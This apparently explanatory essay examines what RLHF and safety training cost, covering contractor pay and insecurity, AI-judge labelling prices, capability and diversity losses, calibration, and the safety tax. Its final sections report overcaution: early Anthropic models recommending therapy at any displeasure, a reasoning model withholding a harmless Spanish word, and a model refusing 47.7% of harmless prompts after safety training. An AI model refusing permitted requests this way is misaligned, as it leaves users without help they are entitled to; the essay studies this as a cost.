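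These standards, called rubrics, give AI judges criteria for marking answers to open-ended tasks. In an example from the RLHF Book, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition, and the rubric has ten criteria. Five are strict rules, such as that each artefact must come from a different culture and period, and the others are general principles, such as clear and engaging writing. A rubric can score as many answers to the same prompt as the developer generates, whereas a comparison judges only two. An hour of an expert's time therefore yields more scored answers, which helps explain why labs will pay so much for it.

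Mercor's revenue comes from both kinds of work, and one contractor did both in her first two projects for the company. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and content marketer, first wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal, as material for SFT and rubrics. She then assessed real conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions, which is much closer to the human feedback in RLHF.

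Suppliers are also moving into task environments, simulated software in which a model can practise a job and learn from whether it succeeds. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs them. According to 茄子, some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback for some purposes, though Mercor says human experts will remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

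A developer with no interest in alignment would still want a model that can analyse a contract, so it would buy many of the same rubrics and environments. Only the extra spending needed to align a model belongs in its development tax, so treating all of Mercor's revenue as the cost of RLHF would greatly exaggerate that cost. Supplier revenues also exclude some costs of RLHF, including computing, researchers' salaries and labelling that developers organise themselves. Some preference data involves no wages, because ChatGPT and other products sometimes ask users which of two answers they prefer.

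Computing figures have the same problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training the base model. The RLHF Book puts this at about 5% of the total and predicts that post-training will keep using more computing. That is almost three times InstructGPT's share, but R1 is best known for learning from verifiable rewards, so the increase is weak evidence of how much computing it takes to learn from human preferences.

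### How AI feedback lowers the price of a judgment

AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a language model, called the judge. The developer gives the judge a request and two answers, asks which answer is better and uses its choice as a training label. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so developers often repeat the question with the order reversed. The cost depends mainly on how much text the judge reads and writes.

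*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gave an early estimate of $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, based on Google Cloud's rates for human text labelling. The estimate left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge, as well as the difference in pay between experts and crowdworkers.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. It put the human price at $1.30 per example, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 40,000 examples. An example made entirely by AI cost one or two cents, including writing the conversation and getting 32 verdicts from the judge. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a similar ratio for a simpler job, deciding whether TikTok comments contained hate speech.

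| Task | Human label | AI label | Human price as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing summaries (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Comparing summaries (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30 | $0.019 | 67 |
| Comparing helpful answers (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30 | $0.010 | 127 |
| Spotting hate speech (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 80 |

Human labels vary in price mainly because labelling time and wages differ. The hate-speech labellers earned £9 an hour, or about $12, so 8.3 cents per label paid for roughly 25 seconds of work.

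Banerjee and colleagues compared how much human and synthetic data improved models for the same money. They trained three open base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using SFT and then DPO. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which the models stopped improving or got slightly worse. Human data did little at these budgets. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for helpfulness in two of the three models, but it never caught up in summarisation.

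Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. One model won 41% of its summarisation comparisons before this training, but only 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover its original win rate. Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data generally did worse than spending it all on the better source.

These results probably favour synthetic data somewhat, because one AI model labelled that data and another measured the final performance. Two members of the team judged 50 comparisons per task themselves, and the evaluating model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring but doesn't rule out preferences that AI models share. The price of an AI label also excludes the human work that went into making the model that produced it.

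Lambert's rule of thumb in the RLHF Book is that human preferences are noisier but less biased than AI preferences. Collecting more labels helps average out labellers' scattered mistakes, but more labels from an AI judge that always prefers longer answers will only reinforce that preference. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback, but says that leading labs still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

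Spending on people could rise sharply while the price of a routine judgment fell steeply, partly because AI took over the judgments it could make reliably. Labs could then spend their money on people who knew things the models didn't.

### What the work costs contractors

Only some contractors earn the high advertised rates. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That is an average of about $133 each. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

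Pay for similar work also varies between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertisements open to US residents on December 4, 2026. In a typical category, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, though such a broad category may contain quite different jobs. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people got.

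Workers can lose their hours without warning. Katya enjoyed her first Mercor project and thought the pay was good, but it stopped two days after she joined, and a manager later announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor then offered her another project, and the introductory meeting began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this job too, she worked until she had to sleep. 凤凰网 reported that Mercor also required her to install monitoring software, and that managers never told her whose model she was training. Most of the workers in the 凤凰网 report used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

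The screenwriter Ruth Fowler described a similar experience in an essay excerpted by Longreads. She wrote that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies gave much the same answer.

A few personal accounts can't show how common this is, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the way labs buy data makes such insecurity likely. Mercor depends on a few customers that order particular data for particular models and can change their plans at any time. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had instead used a small team of full-time contractors who could ask the researchers questions in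 a shared chat room.

When a project stops early, the contractor bears much of the cost. Suppose someone keeps two 40-hour weeks free for a job at $45 an hour, but the project ends after 16 hours. The contractor earns $720, or $9 for each hour set aside, while the supplier records 16 hours at $45. The other 64 hours are an external cost, except to the extent that the hourly rate compensates for the risk. The developer may also get poorer data, since a person judging chatbot conversations late on a Sunday night, afraid to stop, is unlikely to be at their most careful.

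## Does RLHF make a model less capable or less varied?

RLHF can also make a model less capable, which is the part of the alignment tax that Leike called a performance tax. In the first measurements, OpenAI's models scored lower on several tests, while Anthropic's larger models improved. Most later studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, so they can't show which stage of post-training caused a difference. The case that RLHF makes answers less varied is stronger, because the mathematics predicts it and a study that compared the stages found it.

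### OpenAI's losses and the repair

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF left their models worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. In SQuAD and DROP, a model answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, it picks which of several endings best fits a description of an everyday event.

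The RLHF objective does little to preserve skills that the training prompts rarely require. The KL penalty limits drift from the model's starting behaviour only on those prompts, which in this case came from OpenAI's customers. More than 96% of the project's data was in English, so a model could change little on those prompts and still get worse at French.

The team's repair was to mix some ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning. This adds a third term to the objective:

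(average of r(x, y)) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × (average of log π(z))

Here z is a passage of pre-training text, and log π(z) is higher when the model finds that passage more predictable. The weight γ sets how much this predictability counts in the objective. Suppose a change to the model would raise the average reward by 0.2, lower the average of log π(z) by 0.05 and leave the KL term unchanged. With γ = 2, the change adds 0.2 to the objective and subtracts 0.1, so training favors it. With γ = 10, it subtracts 0.5 instead, so training avoids it.

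OpenAI called this version PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to models trained this way. The extra term greatly reduced the losses on the four tests, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. However, they liked the larger PPO-ptx models' answers slightly less on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

RLHF's reinforcement learning stage may not have caused all of the original losses. OpenAI compared the finished models with GPT-3, so the SFT stage could have contributed. The team ran SFT for 16 passes through the demonstrations because further passes improved human ratings, even though the models began to overfit after the first. The success of the repair doesn't show which stage caused the losses, since training on pre-training text could restore skills lost at either one.

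### Anthropic's alignment bonuses

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) got much better results at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tested models of several sizes on seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, school science, common sense, word prediction and trivia. Small models scored worse after RLHF, an alignment tax the team called "severe". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters beat their base versions when the prompt contained only the question, and matched them when it also contained a few worked examples. Trivia was the only benchmark on which the larger models did not improve. The team called the gains alignment bonuses and gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises ability.

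Worked examples show a base model what kind of answer the question calls for. If RLHF had given the larger models new knowledge or better reasoning, they should have kept their lead when both versions saw the examples. The lead disappeared, which suggests that RLHF had mainly taught them to attempt the question properly. That is valuable to a customer who doesn't want to write examples, but it isn't quite a gain in underlying ability. Anthropic's coding result fits this reading. RLHF on ordinary conversations improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, and the team presumed that this came from better instruction-following in general.

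OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their models on HellaSwag and got opposite results. Anthropic didn't use a pre-training mix, so OpenAI's repair isn't always necessary. Anthropic also had no separate SFT stage and trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and the two projects differed in too many ways to tell what caused the opposite results. Bai and colleagues thought size mattered, because larger networks are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones. They warned that research on small models alone could lead to false conclusions about large ones. Much of the later research on the alignment tax uses small models.

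### Averaging the old model with the new

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chatbot conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured only what changed in the second stage, to separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT.

Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate whichever of its own answers a reward model scores highest. This is simpler than PPO, but the reward model plays the same role, and the team repeated parts of the work with PPO and DPO. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. For this small model, at least, the preference stage caused a loss that grew with more training.

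The best remedy they found was very simple. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before the preference stage and θ for those afterwards, the averaged model is:

θ₀ + α × (θ − θ₀)

Setting α = 0 gives the old model and α = 1 gives the new one. The team recommended α = 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of the change made by training, and reported that this consistently reduced the tax without hurting alignment performance. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping training early and penalising changes to the parameters. It also beat replaying pre-training text, a method similar to OpenAI's, on two of three benchmarks. The replayed text was up to four times as large as the RLHF data but covered only about 0.01% of the model's original pre-training data.

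A refined version of averaging uses different ratios for the early, middle and late layers of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open model, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and they don't measure how much capability RLHF removes, because Zephyr's developers used DPO. But averaging needs only two saved copies of a model and no further training, so developers can recover, at almost no expense, part of a skill that preference training has damaged. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that part of the alignment tax remained.

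### Do finished assistants reason worse than base models?

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) reported much larger losses. They compared open base models of up to a trillion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, the same models after post-training. The most striking gaps were on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

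| Problems solved on GSM8K | Base | Tuned | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B, no worked examples | 90.8% | about 58% | −32.7 points |
| Llama 3 70B, eight worked examples | 95.4% | 91.5% | −3.9 points |
| Kimi-K2, no worked examples | 98.9% | about 68% | −31.2 points |
| Kimi-K2, eight worked examples | 97.9% | 95.8% | −2.1 points |

Eight examples removed most of the gap, so the tuned models could do the mathematics. The base and tuned models also generated their answers differently. Each had 20 attempts at a problem and got credit if any of them was right. The base models started their attempts with different first words and then followed the likeliest continuation of each. The tuned models sampled from their usual distribution, so their 20 attempts could be nearly identical.

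An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt. Over 20 attempts, it has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of solving a given problem. A second model gives the same answer every time and is right on 60% of problems, so it still scores 60% after 20 attempts. The first model scores higher on the benchmark, but a customer who reads one answer would much prefer the second. The obvious check is to use the same method for both kinds of model, but the team left that to future work.

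Munjal and colleagues' other results are mixed. On a harder mathematics test, post-training raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 29% to 67%. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, base models outscored their post-trained versions in six of eight pairs. The two widest gaps are somewhat suspect, because the paper gives identical scores in six of seven categories for base models from two different developers. Scores also depended on the marking software. On the harder mathematics test, a tuned Qwen model scored 10.8 points below its base version with one program and 0.8 points below with another. The study did not separate the effects of SFT, DPO and RLHF, so even a well-founded loss could be attributed only to post-training as a whole.

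*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) found that tuned models did better than base models when forced to change their wording. Each time a model was about to begin a new word, the researchers blocked its first choice and made it use the second. Post-training raised the share of GSM8K problems a model still solved, out of those it had solved undisturbed, from 8% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 15% to 45% for OLMo-2-7B and from 25% to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, from 14% to 16%, although the 70B version improved a great deal on a similar measure. The benefit was small for trivia questions. Almost none of the programs written by any model still worked, because Python keywords such as "return" have no synonyms.

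This matters commercially because products often push a model away from the wording it would otherwise produce, for instance by banning certain words or requiring a fixed format. It is also consistent with the GSM8K result, since a base model can produce a right answer somewhere among 20 varied attempts and still go wrong when something disturbs a single attempt. As with the first study, though, Kamijo and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which stage of post-training helped.

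Apparent gains from tuning may be as misleading as apparent losses. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, began with published scores in which tuned versions of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model beat the base version by an average of 27 points. They then gave every model the same practice and tested it again. The models first did reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, which taught them the format, and then practised on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, where they were rewarded for giving their own most frequent answer. The gap almost vanished. Models scored nearly as well on questions held back from the practice, so they had not just memorised the test. One model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead.

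This study tuned its models with SFT and verifiable rewards, so the result can't be attributed to RLHF. The result does explain why benchmark comparisons are so hard to interpret, because a change in score can reflect familiarity with the task instead of ability. That distinction matters less to customers, who can't retrain a model before asking it a question.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that preference training can reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Yuan trained a four-billion-parameter model on preferences about company filings, using DPO and an extra term that kept the preferred answers likely. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from a filing, by 3.52 points at writing structured tool requests, and by 30 points at routing, where the model had to reply with only one of five labels.

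About two-thirds of the preference pairs favoured analytical answers of roughly 200 words, and none involved routing. The model may have learned a style that didn't suit one-label replies, though Yuan treated this as an untested hypothesis. Scores again depended on the marking method. Midway through training, extraction accuracy was 62% under strict marking and 99% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer. The problem arose with one DPO recipe, so it isn't direct evidence about RLHF, but a reward model that favoured long answers could plausibly cause the same trouble.

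### Why the answers become more alike

When the KL penalty is light (λ is small), the factor exp(reward/λ) turns slight differences in score into large differences in frequency. Suppose a model tells ten jokes equally often, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. People barely prefer each joke to the one ranked just below it, choosing it in only 52.5% of comparisons. With λ = 1, the best joke appears 15% of the time, up from 10%. With λ = 0.1, it appears 63% of the time, the top three jokes make up 95% of the output, and the chance that two users hear the same joke rises from 10% to 46%.

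The narrowing in this example follows from the objective, which scores one answer at a time and so gives no credit for telling a joke that other users haven't heard. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, review theoretical work that treats this narrowing as built into standard RLHF. According to one of the papers they cite, preserving the full range of people's preferences would require a different penalty, one that rewards a wider spread of answers.

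Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined each stage of the pipeline in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Compared with SFT, RLHF did better on inputs unlike those in training but produced less varied output. This loss of variety is better evidence against RLHF than most of the comparisons above, because the study compared RLHF with SFT instead of with a base model. A company whose customers send unpredictable requests might well accept less varied output in exchange for better results on unfamiliar inputs.

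SFT also affects variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the spread of the model's next-token predictions and the variety of its complete answers at each stage of training. SFT and reward-based training affected these two measures differently, so a single diversity score can't show what each stage does.

In 2025, a larger worry arose that different companies' models might all be giving the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected open-ended requests from real users and measured how similar the answers were, both within one model and between models. In its best-known example, the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" reportedly fell into just two clusters.

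Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example using several methods of analysis and found results inconsistent with the two-cluster description. They also objected to the original baseline, which compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. This choice of baseline accounted for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the hivemind is real.

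Even if models from different companies give similar answers, RLHF may not be the cause. Companies train their base models on much of the same web text, which would make their answers similar before RLHF. To implicate RLHF, a study would have to show that the models grow more alike during that stage.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If half the answers have 94% confidence but only 70% are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 ×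 0, or 0.12.

GPT-4 is the best-known case of lost calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on that model as finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) similarly found that the Llama 2 base model was well calibrated, while the answers of its RLHF-trained chat version depended more on how the researchers phrased the question.

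The process that concentrates probability on a few jokes can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a 70% probability on each of a set of questions, and is right on 70% of them. Suppose also that the reward model always scores that answer one point higher than the alternative because it sounds more plausible, whether or not it is right. With λ = 0.5, the odds in the answer's favour grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 95%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

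Real reward models can make matters worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models often scored confident answers higher, whether or not they were correct. It also reports that having a tuned model state its confidence in words or numbers is a partial remedy. These statements tend to be better calibrated than the model's internal probabilities, though they are still prone to overconfidence.

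RLHF isn't the only training method that makes models more overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that training with verifiable rewards does too, so a developer that switched to it wouldn't escape the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an automatic check gives the same reward for a correct answer at 51% confidence as at 99%. Base models aren't always well calibrated either. On the mathematical reasoning tests in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, every base model had a calibration error above 0.3. The contrast between a calibrated base model and an overconfident assistant therefore holds for some tasks, especially multiple choice, but not for all.

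### Predicting what people will do

Some customers want a model to imitate people, for example to guess how shoppers will respond to an offer. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested this on 10,050 decisions people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. They showed each model the history of a game and measured how closely the probabilities it gave to the possible choices, such as accepting or rejecting an offer, tracked what the person had done. Across 120 pairs of base and aligned models, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

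The prompt format didn't explain the result. Base models still won about five times as often, whether both versions received plain text or the chat format that only the aligned version had trained on.

Aligned models won, however, when there was no history to consider. They led by 57 to 14 in games played only once and by 62 to 28 in choices between lotteries. They also led in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, but fell behind from the second round on. This pattern makes general forgetting an unlikely explanation, since a model that had lost ability in general should do worse everywhere.

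The team's explanation is that raters reward behaviour they approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, so the model learns how people ought to behave. This helps it predict simple one-off choices, where people stay fairly close to textbook theory, but not what they do once they start to bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. The explanation fits the theory of narrowing, because training would suppress the behaviour that raters dislike. But the aligned models had typically been through SFT as well as RLHF or DPO, and the experiment didn't test the stages separately. All the models were open, because companies with closed models don't release the base versions needed for such a comparison.

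### Which losses would a paying user notice?

Few of OpenAI's early customers would have noticed a slightly lower score on SQuAD or DROP, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues studied. A translation company would care more about performance on French, but it would compare the product with other translation tools rather than with a base model it had never used.

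Most users would find the base model's failings far more obvious. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked models to label news claims as real, fake or ambiguous. Given evidence that included coverage from after the event, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was right 33% of the time, about what it would score by always giving the same label. The tuned Llama 3.3 70B was right 70% of the time. The researchers attributed the base models' failure to not putting their verdicts in the form the test required. But a model that can't deliver a verdict is no use to a customer who needs one, even if it has the ability to judge the claim.

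Loss of variety is the drawback that individual users can see most easily. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, describes how prose starts to sound the same and how hard it is to get unrhymed poems from models, and argues that this cripples creative writing. A novelist who asks for 20 plots will quickly notice the sameness, but someone who wants one good recipe may never notice it. A bank answering the same question from thousands of customers would probably prefer similar answers.

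A business that connects a model to other software would also notice a broken format at once. A 30-point fall in routing accuracy, like the one in Yuan's DPO experiment, sends a large share of requests to the wrong place. Overconfidence does similar damage but is harder to notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a customer-support system that labels messages as billing problems with 94% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 such messages, the company would expect 60 mistakes and get 300. The company could discover the error by checking a sample and then adjust its threshold, but a person chatting with an assistant rarely has hundreds of checked answers to compare.

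A firm that uses an aligned model to simulate its customers may be in the worst position. The simulated customers will seem reasonable, so the firm won't learn that real customers hold grudges unless it studies them too. Losses of variety like this barely affect the model's sales, so its developer has little commercial reason to repair them.

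## What does it cost to train a model to refuse?

Refusals are the hard case for the claim that RLHF is worth its cost. A user who asks how to pick a lock and is refused gets nothing for their money, unlike one who asks for a summary and gets a good one. The refusal may still be wise, but the people it may have protected are probably not customers. The main exception is when the buyer is not the user and wants some requests refused. A bank, for example, doesn't want the chatbot on its website to write insults for anyone who asks.

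Training a model to refuse can make it worse at tasks unrelated to danger, a loss called the safety tax. It can also make the model refuse legitimate requests, so customers get fewer useful answers even if it reasons as well as before.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's early assistants by collecting two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer, which the team treated as the one to avoid.

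A reward model trained on only the helpfulness comparisons or only the harmlessness comparisons did much worse on the other set than guessing, which gets half of them right. The model trained on helpfulness usually scored the more harmful answer higher, because an explanation of how to rob a bank is more helpful to the person asking than a refusal.

Training on a mixture of both sets largely solved this, especially for larger models. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The team suggested that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones, which would let them apply a different standard to each.

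A good reward model didn't guarantee a good assistant, though. Earlier in the project, many of the RLHF models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training that put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model can score well on a dangerous request just by recognising it and replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

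The team's method of collecting data made matters worse. Because crowdworkers had picked out the more harmful answers, the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but little about what a very good reply would be. The team wanted the model to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Their later models were very helpful, and it was much harder to get harmful answers from them than from models trained for helpfulness alone.

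In this case the unwanted caution did come from RLHF, and the developer could reduce it by changing the mix of prompts.

### A larger loss in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a much more serious loss in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They followed a simplified version of DeepSeek's process for R1, with reasoning training first and safety training second. For the first stage, they used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had already built from Qwen-32B-instruct.

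In the second stage, they used SFT to train the model on 1,000 harmful questions with safer replies, making five passes through the examples. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every reply consists of the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal. In SafeChain, a DeepSeek model generated the replies, which contain long reasoning about each question.

The team tested reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). To test safety, they gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful.

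| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal more than reversed that, but left the model worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. SafeChain preserved most of the model's reasoning ability but left almost a third of its answers harmful. DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and SafeChain took fifteen, so the development tax was almost negligible even though the performance tax was very large.

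Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by only one point. It lowered the score of the other, LIMO-32B, by eight points without making the model safer, as LIMO's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

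The paper's example is a question about the Spanish equivalent of the F-word. Before safety training, s1.1-32B reached a correct answer. After training on SafeChain, it still didn't refuse, but it no longer gave the right word. The change made the model less useful to a student of Spanish, and it is hard to see whom it protected.

These results are weak evidence about RLHF, because the safety stage used SFT. The safety data also contained no ordinary problems, so nothing in that stage encouraged the model to retain its mathematical ability. DeepSeek reports that R1's last training stage used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues showed how much reasoning ability a model can lose when a developer adds refusals without also training on reasoning, which is probably more than it would lose at a well-funded lab.

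### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek-derived model because SafeChain's text resembled what the model would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a method. Before safety training, they have the model rewrite the reasoning and reply in each example in its own words. If a rewritten passage exceeds 5,000 tokens or includes commentary on the task, they use the original instead.

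Ordinary SFT on three safety datasets lowered s1.1-7B's average reasoning accuracy by 17 to 39 points, while SFT on the rewritten data lowered it by 9 to 16 and kept safety scores close to those from ordinary SFT. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and reasoning got worse as the team added more of the original safety data. The model could apparently already recognize harmful requests, so much of the usual training may harm reasoning without adding much safety.

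Another approach changes the training step instead of the data. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which moving the parameters would increase that loss fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. Suppose g is the gradient for safety and u is a direction, of length one, in which changes affect general ability. Gradient projection replaces g with:

g − (g · u) u

In a toy model with two parameters, let the safety gradient be g = (3, 4) and let u = (1, 0) represent the abilities to protect. Then g · u = 3, and removing the component of g along u leaves the projected gradient (0, 4). Safety training still changes the second parameter but not the first. The protection is approximate because it assumes small steps, and it covers only the abilities that u represents.

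Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, estimated two such directions and updated them during training. One came from a few hundred examples of helpful answers and the other from examples about truthfulness. The researchers applied SFT and then DPO to Qwen and Llama models. This training most harmed the models' ability to follow precise instructions, measured with the IFEval test. Projection restored almost all of that ability in Qwen and slightly more than half in Llama.

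The recovery somewhat reduced Llama's safety gains. Its score on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, was 56.6 before training, 99.9 after ordinary training and 94.5 after training with projection. Projection also made SFT about 60% slower. Mixing in general data, the remedy closest to OpenAI's, took even longer and weakened the safety training considerably.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o judging each response to a harmful prompt on whether the reasoning considered safety, whether any part was malicious, whether the answer agreed with the reasoning, and whether the answer offered something useful. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but having an AI judge apply written guidelines is closer to grading with a rubric than to running a unit test. The model was trained on mathematics and coding at the same time, and projection was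 used only when the safety gradient conflicted with the reasoning gradient.

The table shows general ability before safety training, after ordinary safety training, and after the improved version. For the DeepSeek model, the ordinary version is PPO with a single safety reward. The scores come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | Before | Ordinary | Improved | Loss left |
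| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
| Projection, Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 0.4 |
| Projection, Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 9.6 |
| Safety rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Sun, Liu and colleagues) | 65.5 | 62.1 | 64.8 | 0.7 |

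The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average score rose 0.5 points after training. But the averages don't show some losses on individual tests. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and gains on the other tests offset less than half of that drop.

The ordinary version in the last row is the closest of these to RLHF, although its reward came from an AI model. The model it trained lost only 3.4 points, and the same model lost 4 when trained instead with SFT on a dataset called STAR-1. When Xie and colleagues used STAR-1 to train s1.1-7B, that model lost 17 points. The two teams used different tests, but a gap that wide suggests the safety tax depends heavily on the model and the training recipe.

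### Refusals of legitimate requests

The improved training in *SAVeR²* nearly eliminated the loss of general ability, but the model still became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The team measured this with three sets of harmless prompts that often resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about "killing" a computer program. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. When the team added a reward for recognising harmless prompts and answering them properly, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, and the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

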